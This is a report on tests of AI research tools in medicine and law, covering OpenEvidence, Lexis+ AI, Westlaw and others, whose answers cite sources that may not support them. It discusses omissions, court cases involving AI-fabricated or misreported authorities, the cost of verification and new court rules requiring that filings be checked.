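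OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, but the researchers who analysed the results do not work for the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, and the tool won by a smaller margin among those who did not.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the two teams disagree partly because the NYU team drew its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. That can't explain all of the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench, and on 187 HealthBench questions Feng and colleagues' physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14.1 points. The NYU team had three AI models grade the HealthBench answers, and AI judges can differ from doctors. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same pairs as their physicians, it favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated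 slightly negatively with the physicians'. But the AI judges in that test mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so the choice of judge may not explain the opposite results either. The two teams also tested different versions of GPT and Claude.

Neither study can settle whether the citations support the answers. In Feng and colleagues' test, OpenEvidence's largest lead was 38.8 points for source quality, but in that main analysis the physicians saw the answers without citations. A third of the physicians did see citations, and the results were similar. Half of all ratings took no more than about two minutes, which leaves little time to open a source. The physicians also agreed only slightly better than chance on which answer was easier to verify.

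A preference for an answer is also not evidence that patients do better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### Questions from patients

There is less evidence on tools for the general public. In the 2024 SourceCheckup test, GPT-4 with retrieval did worst on questions from Reddit. Its sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to these, compared with a little over half across all questions. Lay questions may have no clear answer and often touch several areas of medicine. Everyday wording is probably not the main cause of the low score, since the search in Kim and colleagues' study found more of the needed facts for patients' questions than for exam-style ones.

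The NYU team's test of 100 real questions included AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows at the top of its search results. The specialised clinical tools performed about as well as these summaries, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). But the questions came from physicians, who know the technical terms and which details to include, so the result doesn't show how good the summaries are for a parent who types in a child's symptoms.

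Patients are also less able than physicians to catch a bad citation. A physician may notice that a dose looks wrong before opening any source, but a patient may have only the citation to go on, and it can make the advice seem better supported than it is. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI health information for patients, found reports of invented references and of real ones cited for things they did not contain. Models often gave no references unless the user asked.

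### OpenEvidence outside the United States

An answer can also be accurate for one country and incomplete for another. In *Promise or Precaution* (2026), Benjamin, Masters and colleagues tested OpenEvidence in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman. In June and July 2025, 11 clinicians entered prompts about ten common conditions, starting each prompt with their hospital and country. They rated only answers in their own specialty, for a total of 80 ratings.

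The clinicians judged 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but 73% got one of the top two grades for completeness. In Kenya, OpenEvidence left malaria out of its list of possible causes of a child's fever. In Canada, its answer about a patient with a suspected heart attack did not cite the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines.

Most of the references were American, and none came from the Global South, even though the prompts named the country. The American clinicians mostly agreed that the references included work by local experts, while the other clinicians mostly disagreed. The paper's text and table give different median ratings for this question, but in both, the two groups' medians differ by three points on a five-point scale.

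The study is too small to support firm conclusions about any country. Three clinicians gave all the American ratings, four of the other eight worked in Taiwan, and the raters had also written the study. The results can't distinguish a stricter rater in one country from a worse answer there. But anyone who reads the answer can see that it omits malaria, regardless of the ratings. That answer dates from mid-2025, and OpenEvidence changes continually.

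A small check from 2026 suggests the tilt toward American sources has continued. Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth research feature about cervical screening for women aged 18 to 30. In April it gave 13 references, 12 of them American. In May the same question on the same account produced 23 references, 19 of them American. UpToDate's article on the subject had 74 references, 50 of them American. Martyniuk and McNeil advise Canadian users to state in the question that they are not in the United States, though the six-country study suggests this may not be enough. Because the references changed within a month, two doctors who ask the same question may also receive different evidence.

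### Omissions

An entailment check tests only the claims an answer makes, so it can't detect what the answer leaves out. Suppose a doctor asks how an 80-year-old should start the fictional drug tarvolin, and the system replies, "Start at 2.5 mg once a day." The answer cites the current guideline, which gives that dose, so its citation recall and precision are both 100%. But the guideline also requires a kidney test before the first dose, because the kidneys remove most of the drug. In a patient with failing kidneys, tarvolin could build up to a dangerous level over repeated doses. A doctor who opened the cited passage would still find the dose confirmed.

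The list in the Kenyan case could cause harm in the same way. Each disease on it may be a reasonable explanation for the fever, supported by a good paper. But if the doctor relies on the list and does not test for malaria, the child may go without treatment for an infection that can kill within days. An experienced doctor in Kenya would think of malaria anyway. The risk is greater with the doctors most likely to need the list, those who are still training or have just arrived from a country without malaria.

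A score that counts only failed claims can improve when an answer omits facts. Longer answers are more likely to contain a failure, so a developer could improve the answer-level rate by making the system write less, and the shorter answers might leave out the kidney test. Retrieval can also cause omissions without anyone intending it, as when the models in Kim and colleagues' study left out facts that the search had missed.

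A test can detect omissions only if it has a list of what the answer should contain. Kim and colleagues had medical experts define the must-have statements for each question. Krump, Blasingame and colleagues used a less labor-intensive method on OpenEvidence and seven other research tools in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (2026). ChatGPT wrote 12 clinical questions and then collected every separate medical concept from the eight tools' answers. The team sorted the concepts into essential and nice to have, and consulted experienced information scientists at each step.

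This method can show that one tool left out a warning that another gave. But the list can contain only what at least one tool wrote. If all eight had answered the question about the child in Kenya without mentioning malaria, malaria would not have been on the list, and none would have lost a point for leaving it out.

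## What tests and court cases in law show

Lawyers in the United States do much of their research in two subscription databases, Lexis and Westlaw. Their owners, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, added AI tools in late 2023 that search the databases and write an answer. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company published test results to support these claims. Magesh, Surani and colleagues ran their own test in the spring of 2024 and reported it in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

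### 202 questions for three legal tools

The team publicly registered its questions before testing the tools, so it could not later keep only questions that made the tools look bad. Forty came from existing collections, including bar exam practice questions, and the team wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | A bar exam question, or what a court decided in a particular case |
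| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the states of the Sixth Circuit, must an employer accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case showing that a pedestrian who blocks the sun from solar panels can be charged with theft. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search court decisions and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI, comes from Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw, and searches only guides and articles written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions without searching any documents.

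People with legal expertise graded every answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support one of its main points. A source from the wrong jurisdiction also failed. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or made a correct statement without citing a source.

Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the answer is right.

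These are answer-level results. The last column, worked out from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | about half |

All three tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. But when the team compared only direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from answering less often. The comparison may also have put GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage, because its instructions included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from declining to answer.

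With 202 questions, chance alone could move Lexis+ AI's 17% by about five percentage points in either direction and Westlaw's 33% by six or seven, but the gap between the two is too large for chance to explain. Grading adds some uncertainty too. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, graded 48 of the answers and matched them on 85.4%.

Part of that gap comes from length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same independent chance of an error per word, its error rate among complete answers would have risen from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

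Before this study, the best-known figures came from Dahl and colleagues (2024), who tested general models without retrieval. Magesh and colleagues summarise their result as hallucinations on 58% to 82% of legal questions. Those models are long out of date. Comparing the two studies also can't show how much retrieval helps, because they used different questions.

### Real cases cited for the wrong law

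Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real legal sources. These are five of them:

| Tool | What the answer stated | What the source shows |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. | The court decided the opposite. |
| Westlaw | A federal appeals court recognised a sentencing law as unconstitutional. | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected it. |
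| Westlaw | Nebraska's highest court reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court. | A state court cannot do that on federal law, and this one had not even cited the decision. |
| Lexis+ AI | Police may search a car for a driver's papers under the *Arturo D.* case, with a citation to *People v. Lopez*. | *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* |
| Lexis+ AI | A Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a crime, with a citation to *Byrd v. State*. | In *Byrd*, the court struck that law down. |

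The Missouri example shows why checking single passages is risky in law. A judgment usually describes a statute before ruling on it. A checker that read only the description in *Byrd* would find that it supports the answer, and would miss that the law no longer applies, because the ruling against it comes elsewhere in the same document.

The tools could also do well on hard questions. One question wrongly assumed that a six-year deadline applied to a certain kind of claim by dismissed employees. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the section of the law that Congress had since amended.

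### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to LawNext, a news site on legal technology, Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to it three times, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The company objected that that tool was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The executive who said "nearly zero" had also been talking about the Westlaw tool, and mainly about made-up cases and statutes.

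One example in the study seemed to prove the company's point. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell*, but when Ask Practical Law AI was asked why she dissented, it answered as if she had and added more false information. Greg Lambert, who manages research at a law firm, asked the Westlaw tool the same question, and it corrected the mistake.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that they would test it, but that academics alone should not have to supply the evidence on products that companies sell. The team ran its questions through the tool in late May. It gave accurate answers more than twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The company was right that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, but the Westlaw tool was riskier for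 a lawyer who relies on the answers without checking them.

LexisNexis said its own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that the researchers defined hallucination more broadly than usual. It used "hallucination-free" to mean that each linked citation leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question. They also asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

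LexisNexis's strongest objection is that the 17% figure describes a version of Lexis+ AI that it had already replaced when the study came out. The company released the new version in late April 2024, after the researchers had finished testing the old one.

### Unemployment law in 50 states

Lawyers often need to know which states have a certain rule, and both companies sell AI tools that survey all 50. Afane and colleagues, again including Daniel Ho, tested these tools in a later study, published in March 2026, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a 200-page US Department of Labor survey that takes a team of federal lawyers more than six months to compile.

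The researchers also tested their own program, STARA. It splits each state's laws into provisions, following the laws' own structure, and adds the relevant definitions and cross-references to each one. A language model then judges which provisions answer the question.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
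| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Best ordinary RAG system in an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Westlaw answered "yes" too readily, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the states that had a rule. Both may have done little better than a program that ignores the question. Westlaw's 596 wrong "yes" answers, together with its other scores, suggest that "yes" was right for only about 40% of the questions, not the 50% in the last row. If so, always answering "no" would have been right about 60% of the time.

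Many of Westlaw's errors came from citing provisions on a related topic. One question asked which states may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting the debt from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw cited provisions on recovering food stamps and on child support, but neither allows this deduction. In other answers, both commercial tools cited laws on subjects such as employment discrimination because those laws contained similar words.

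Westlaw was at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters of input. The researchers had to cut most of the explanation that normally accompanied each question, though they left the questions unchanged. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters and received the full explanation, so short input cannot have caused its misses.

The accuracy of Lexis+ AI also depended on how many states a search covered. When the team asked it 24 of the questions in a survey of all the states, and again for three states at a time, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who noticed this could ask about a few states at a time, but nothing in a single survey would reveal the problem. Westlaw answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven.

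### Mistakes in the answer key

Only STARA has a corrected score. When the researchers checked its 181 apparently wrong "yes" answers against the statutes, they found that 135 were right and the Department of Labor had missed the relevant provisions. For example, the department's survey listed financial hardship as California's only ground for forgiving overpaid benefits, but the statute also lets the state forgive a debt when recovering it would be unfair.

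The team did not check all of the commercial tools' errors because there were too many. For three of the question types, it found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparently wrong "yes" answers and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. The fairest comparison is therefore between the uncorrected scores of 83%, 64% and 58%, which are all based on the same answer key.

Correcting the answer key for every tool could raise some scores and lower others. A tool would gain a point for each provision it had found that the department missed, but lose one each time it had agreed with the department's mistaken "no". Lexis+ AI seldom answered "yes", so its score could fall.

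The people who built STARA also designed the comparison and checked its errors, so a test by another team would be more convincing. But they published the provisions they relied on, which anyone can look up. STARA is also much slower than the commercial tools, whose vendors promise results in minutes. It takes about 3.3 hours to answer one question about all 50 states, or 50 minutes with several tasks running at once. On average, a 50-state survey would contain four wrong entries even at 92% accuracy, and 21 at Westlaw's 58%.

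### Eight combinations of search and model

The companies do not publish how their tools work, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the search or the model caused an error. Das and colleagues (August 2026) varied the two separately by combining two kinds of search, BM25 and an embedding model called E5, with four language models. They analysed the answers to 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. They counted a claim as failed if the evidence contradicted it or did not address it.

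| Search and model | GDPR: failed claims | GDPR: answers with a failure | Civil code: failed claims | Civil code: answers with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
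| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

Which search method worked better depended on the model. On the GDPR, GPT-5 gave far more faulty answers with E5 than with BM25, even though it made only about half as many claims per answer. GPT-4 did better with E5. A developer therefore has to test search methods with the model that will write the answers before choosing one.

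For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, failed claims clustered in the same answers, even though the share of answers with at least one failed claim (20.1%) was close to the 24% that independent failures would give. Of the 30 answers with a failed claim, 15 had more than one, compared with about one in eight if failures were independent. This was partly because the answers varied in length.

The study also gives "strict" rates, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts. The ordinary rates above include these claims, so the strict rates should never be higher. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1% and the ordinary rate is 1.2%. The paper does not explain this, so the strict rates are hard to use.

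### Questions that assume something false

A person who misunderstands the law may include the mistake in their question. One test question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to begin by correcting the mistake.

The main test contained only 13 questions like this, too few for firm conclusions. Das and colleagues therefore used a second set of 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, which included 26 false-premise questions on the GDPR and, judging by the reported percentages, 31 on the civil code. This table gives the share of answers with at least one failed claim:

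| Search and model | GDPR: all questions | GDPR: false premise | Civil code: all questions | Civil code: false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + Llama3-8B | 42.3% | 53.9% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 38.7% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 25.4% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 54.8% |

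All six systems did worse on false-premise questions about the GDPR than on GDPR questions overall. On the civil code, three of the six did about the same on both. The commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on false-premise questions, so a false premise does not always make a question harder. Some false premises are easier to spot than others, since stealing sunlight from a solar panel sounds absurd, but a public registry of privacy assessments sounds like something the European Union might require.

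The second set also changes the ranking of the models. Das and colleagues write that their main findings held up, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 still mostly beat Llama3-8B. But BM25 with GPT-5, the best combination on the civil code in the main test, went from faults in 8.3% of answers to 33.8%. GPT-4 with the same search improved from 15.5% to 9.9%. A law firm that chose its system from the main test could have seen far more faults than it expected. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

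### Newer models as legal agents

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. The models worked as agents that could search for statutes and use other legal tools over several steps. An AI judge then checked the final answer and the steps before it for 27 kinds of error. These included legal errors, such as a missed exception or a wrong deadline, and process errors, such as misreading a search result.

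The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose agent framework, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 90.9%. Both rates are much higher than the commercial tools' rates, but the two tests are not comparable. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. A long record of an agent's work also gives a grader many more chances to find errors than a short answer does.

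On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the agents' correct answers had a legal error in the reasoning. Even the best system made such errors in 61% of its correct answers. Scores on legal exams can therefore make a model look more dependable than it would be in practice, because a student can pass an exam with the right answer for the wrong reason, while a lawyer has to put the reasons into the brief.

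An agent framework built for legal work reduced the share of GPT-5.4's attempts with a process error to 46.2%, from 60.1% with the general framework. The share with a legal error hardly changed, falling from 90.3% to 90.0%, so better handling of tools did little by itself to improve how the model applied rules to the facts.

### More than 2,000 court matters

Court records show some of the mistakes that people actually filed, rather than answers to questions chosen for a test. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

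According to Demir, the database listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that invented citations were the most common type up to mid-December 2025. One filing can contain both types, as the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* did, so subtracting 933 from the total does not give the number of matters with invented authorities.

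The database probably understates how often people misuse real authorities, since these errors are harder to spot than invented cases. It also cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors courts miss. Its growth may reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by judges, or both.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October. Most of these, 885, involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

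Afane and colleagues write that the reported incidents came largely from consumer chatbots, not legal research platforms. This is hard to confirm because the database names a tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These numbers do not show which kind of tool is safer, since far more people may use one kind than the other.

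### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose area includes Kentucky, described one of the cases involving a legal product in detail in *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky and was appealing a sentence increase for playing a leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

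Howe had a member of his staff upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, which wrote a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. He used the same process for a second brief, which replied to the government. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Both briefs cited real authorities, but three quotations in the first brief did not appear in the sources it named, and two of them appeared again in the second. The judges could not find similar wording anywhere else, so these were not just misplaced citations. The first brief also misreported two of the court's own earlier decisions:

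| Decision | What the brief claimed | What the court had decided |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Washington* | The court reversed a similar sentence increase. | It upheld the increase. |
| *United States v. Anthony* | The court cancelled an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone. | The defendant had admitted directing others. The court cancelled the increase over a counting rule that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. |

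Howe admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The judges replaced him and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

The court did not say in its opinion whether CoCounsel had retrieved the two decisions or described them from memory, so it is unclear which step failed. But the error about *Washington* closely resembles the one about *Robers* that Magesh and colleagues had found in Westlaw's research tool two years earlier. In both, the AI cited a real decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. A check that only confirmed that the cases exist would have passed both citations.

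## What the reader still has to check

Steven Howe had the access and experience to catch both misreported decisions in the *Farris* brief, but he did not check the draft properly. A citation helps readers check an answer only if they can get the source, are able to judge it, and actually open it.

### How often people open a source

Most people who search the web do not open the sources behind an AI summary. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When Google showed a summary, people clicked a link in it on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and someone deciding whether to take a medicine may check more often.

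Citations can raise trust even in people who do not read them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. The result for random citations is more worrying because it suggests that five links unrelated to the advice could reassure a patient.

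### Who can check

Readers also differ in what they can open and what they would notice:

| Reader | Getting the source | Judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Can read most guidelines and abstracts, but not every full paper | Can tell whether the patients in a trial resemble their own |
| Lawyer | Usually has a case database | Knows to look for exceptions and later rulings |
| Patient | Can open public health pages and abstracts | May not realise that a trial in younger adults says little about an 80-year-old |
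| Person without a lawyer | Can find statutes and some decisions for free | May not realise that a deadline applies to shops and not to homes |

Some lawyers have little access too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports what 17 people who work or have worked in public defence in the United States said about their experience with AI. Public defenders represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. One participant, who takes such cases privately, could not afford Westlaw and had only the free database that comes with Washington State bar membership.

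The participants had seen AI tools cite real cases that did not support their answers. One gave the example of asking Westlaw's or Lexis's AI whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions. But a user who read it would find that "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says." Another asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case in which the first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial.

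Both lawyers recognised the problem because they read the cases and knew what they needed from them. Other lawyers may not have time to do this. Cheong and colleagues note that some public defenders in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each. All the participants wanted people to verify AI output, and one worried that lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept it without checking. The interviews are not evidence of how often the tools fail, since the group was small and 59% of participants had never used AI for work.

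Lou and Shin report that in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year, at least one party represents themselves. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Many people without lawyers now use AI, which may be the only help they can get.

Lou and Shin argue that these users are both the most likely to get a wrong answer and the least likely to notice it. If their question contains a popular misconception, the model may answer as if it were true, and the answer will then seem right to them. The argument is plausible, but the claim that these users are the least likely to notice errors lacks direct evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on legal AI, found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

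### What checking costs

Suppose an answer has 20 citations, and each takes five minutes to open, read and compare with the claim. Suppose also that the reader's decision depends on only four of the claims, and that each citation has an independent 10% chance of failing. If the reader catches every failure they look at, the choices are:

| | Check none | Check the four that matter | Check all 20 |
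|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Chance that the decision rests on a failed citation | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance that the answer still contains a failed citation | 88% | 81% | 0% |

A doctor who only wants to know how to start an elderly patient on tarvolin can stop after checking the four. The doctor needs to check the dose and the kidney test, but not the drug's history. A lawyer who files the text in court has to check all 20, because an error in any of them could lead to a sanction.

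The shorter check also requires the reader to know which claims matter. A patient may look up the dose but not the kidney test, because the test sounds like a formality. Even 20 minutes is more than a busy doctor can spend on one question between appointments.

Magesh and colleagues argued that having to verify every statement and citation reduces the time that legal AI tools are supposed to save. A lawyer who could do the research in 90 minutes without AI would lose time by spending 100 minutes on checks. But that comparison can count the same work twice, because a lawyer who finds 20 cases without AI also has to read them. Most of the 100 minutes would therefore not be extra work.

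An AI tool can shorten the search for cases. One experienced research attorney told Cheong and colleagues that in a traditional keyword search, "95% of the cases are going to be bad and 5% good". At that rate, a lawyer has to reject 76 bad cases to find four good ones, which takes 76 minutes at a minute each. An AI tool's bad cases take longer to reject because the tool describes them as if they fit. But if rejecting one takes five minutes and half of the tool's cases are good, the lawyer rejects only four, in 20 minutes. At these speeds, the tool saves time as long as more than about one in five of its cases is good.

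This works if the lawyer treats the answer as a list of leads. Another participant called AI "a launching point for additional cases". A third got a wrong answer from ChatGPT about Washington's state code but found the right one fairly quickly by asking it further questions. A lawyer who stops at the tool's list can still miss the decision that controls the case. Williams points out that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research. Any research the lawyer redoes reduces the time the tool saves.

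### Making sources easier to check

If a system shows the relevant passage beside each claim, the reader does not have to search a 40-page judgment for it. In the example above, cutting each check from five minutes to one would reduce the total from 100 minutes to 20. The reader still needs quick access to the rest of the document, because in a case like *Byrd v. State* the decisive ruling is outside the passage shown.

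Public defenders already work this way with recordings. They search an AI-made transcript for a word, then play the original at that point to check the transcript. If the transcript is wrong there, they lose a few seconds. One participant said that knowing where to fast-forward had "just saved [us] two hours". But the search will miss any place where the transcript got the word wrong.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking AI summaries of sworn testimony taken before a trial. The transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines. The screen shows the summary next to the testimony, highlights the supporting lines, and lists possible problems. In one example, the summary says a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines give the amount but do not mention life insurance, so the prototype marks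 the citation as insufficient.

The prototype also looks for omissions. A model extracts the key facts from the transcript, and the system then marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. This is possible because everything the summary should cover is in one document, whereas in legal research a missing case could be anywhere in the case law.

Farzi and colleagues describe the design but report no test with users. They cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in AI summaries and shortened their editing time. Experts who trust the summaries more and edit them faster do not necessarily catch more mistakes. A better test would be to plant errors in the summaries and compare how many of those errors readers find with and without the highlights.

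Marking unsupported sentences is also risky because the marks usually come from another model, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested raised false alarms and missed errors. Readers who see too many false alarms learn to ignore the marks, and an unmarked sentence can look safer than it is.

### The duty to check in court

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for it, whatever tool they used to write it. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a Texas lawyer over an AI-drafted brief "riddled with fabricated quotations and assertions". Berg (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief* that the judges also rebuked her for not checking the brief and for not being more open about how she had used AI.

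A lawyer who did little of the work on a brief can still be held responsible for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in a Delaware federal court that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. He did not fine the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

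Courts expect lawyers to read every authority they cite, even when it comes from a paid legal research tool. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Demir, who describes the case, also cites appeals court decisions from California and the Sixth Circuit to show that penalties now include fines, fees and referrals to the bar.

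Several courts have put this duty into their filing rules:

- In Florida's state courts, anyone who signs a filing now represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", as LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) reports.
- Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify the citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces. They can end a case over a violation, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.
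- The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule in November 2026 under which filers must certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 it can refuse to consider the affected argument, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine, as Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports.

It is not yet clear whether such rules and penalties make people check. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases of invented citations this year, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. But by October, Charlotin's database already listed more matters from 2026 than from all earlier years combined.

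### Texas and California

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would require lawyers and people representing themselves to state, when they sign a filing, that they have "verified its accuracy", including that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. They would also have to state that the filing is not groundless, but only to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The statement about accuracy has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could still violate the rule.

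Under the Texas proposal, judges must presume good faith, let the signer respond and keep any sanction in proportion to the violation. The rule does not cover disputes about how to interpret a real decision. A brief would presumably violate it by reporting a reversal when the court upheld the ruling, but not by reading a decision more broadly than the other side does.

The court published the proposal in June 2026, took comments until 1 September and expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, possibly with changes. Demir's paper from that month still describes it as a proposal.

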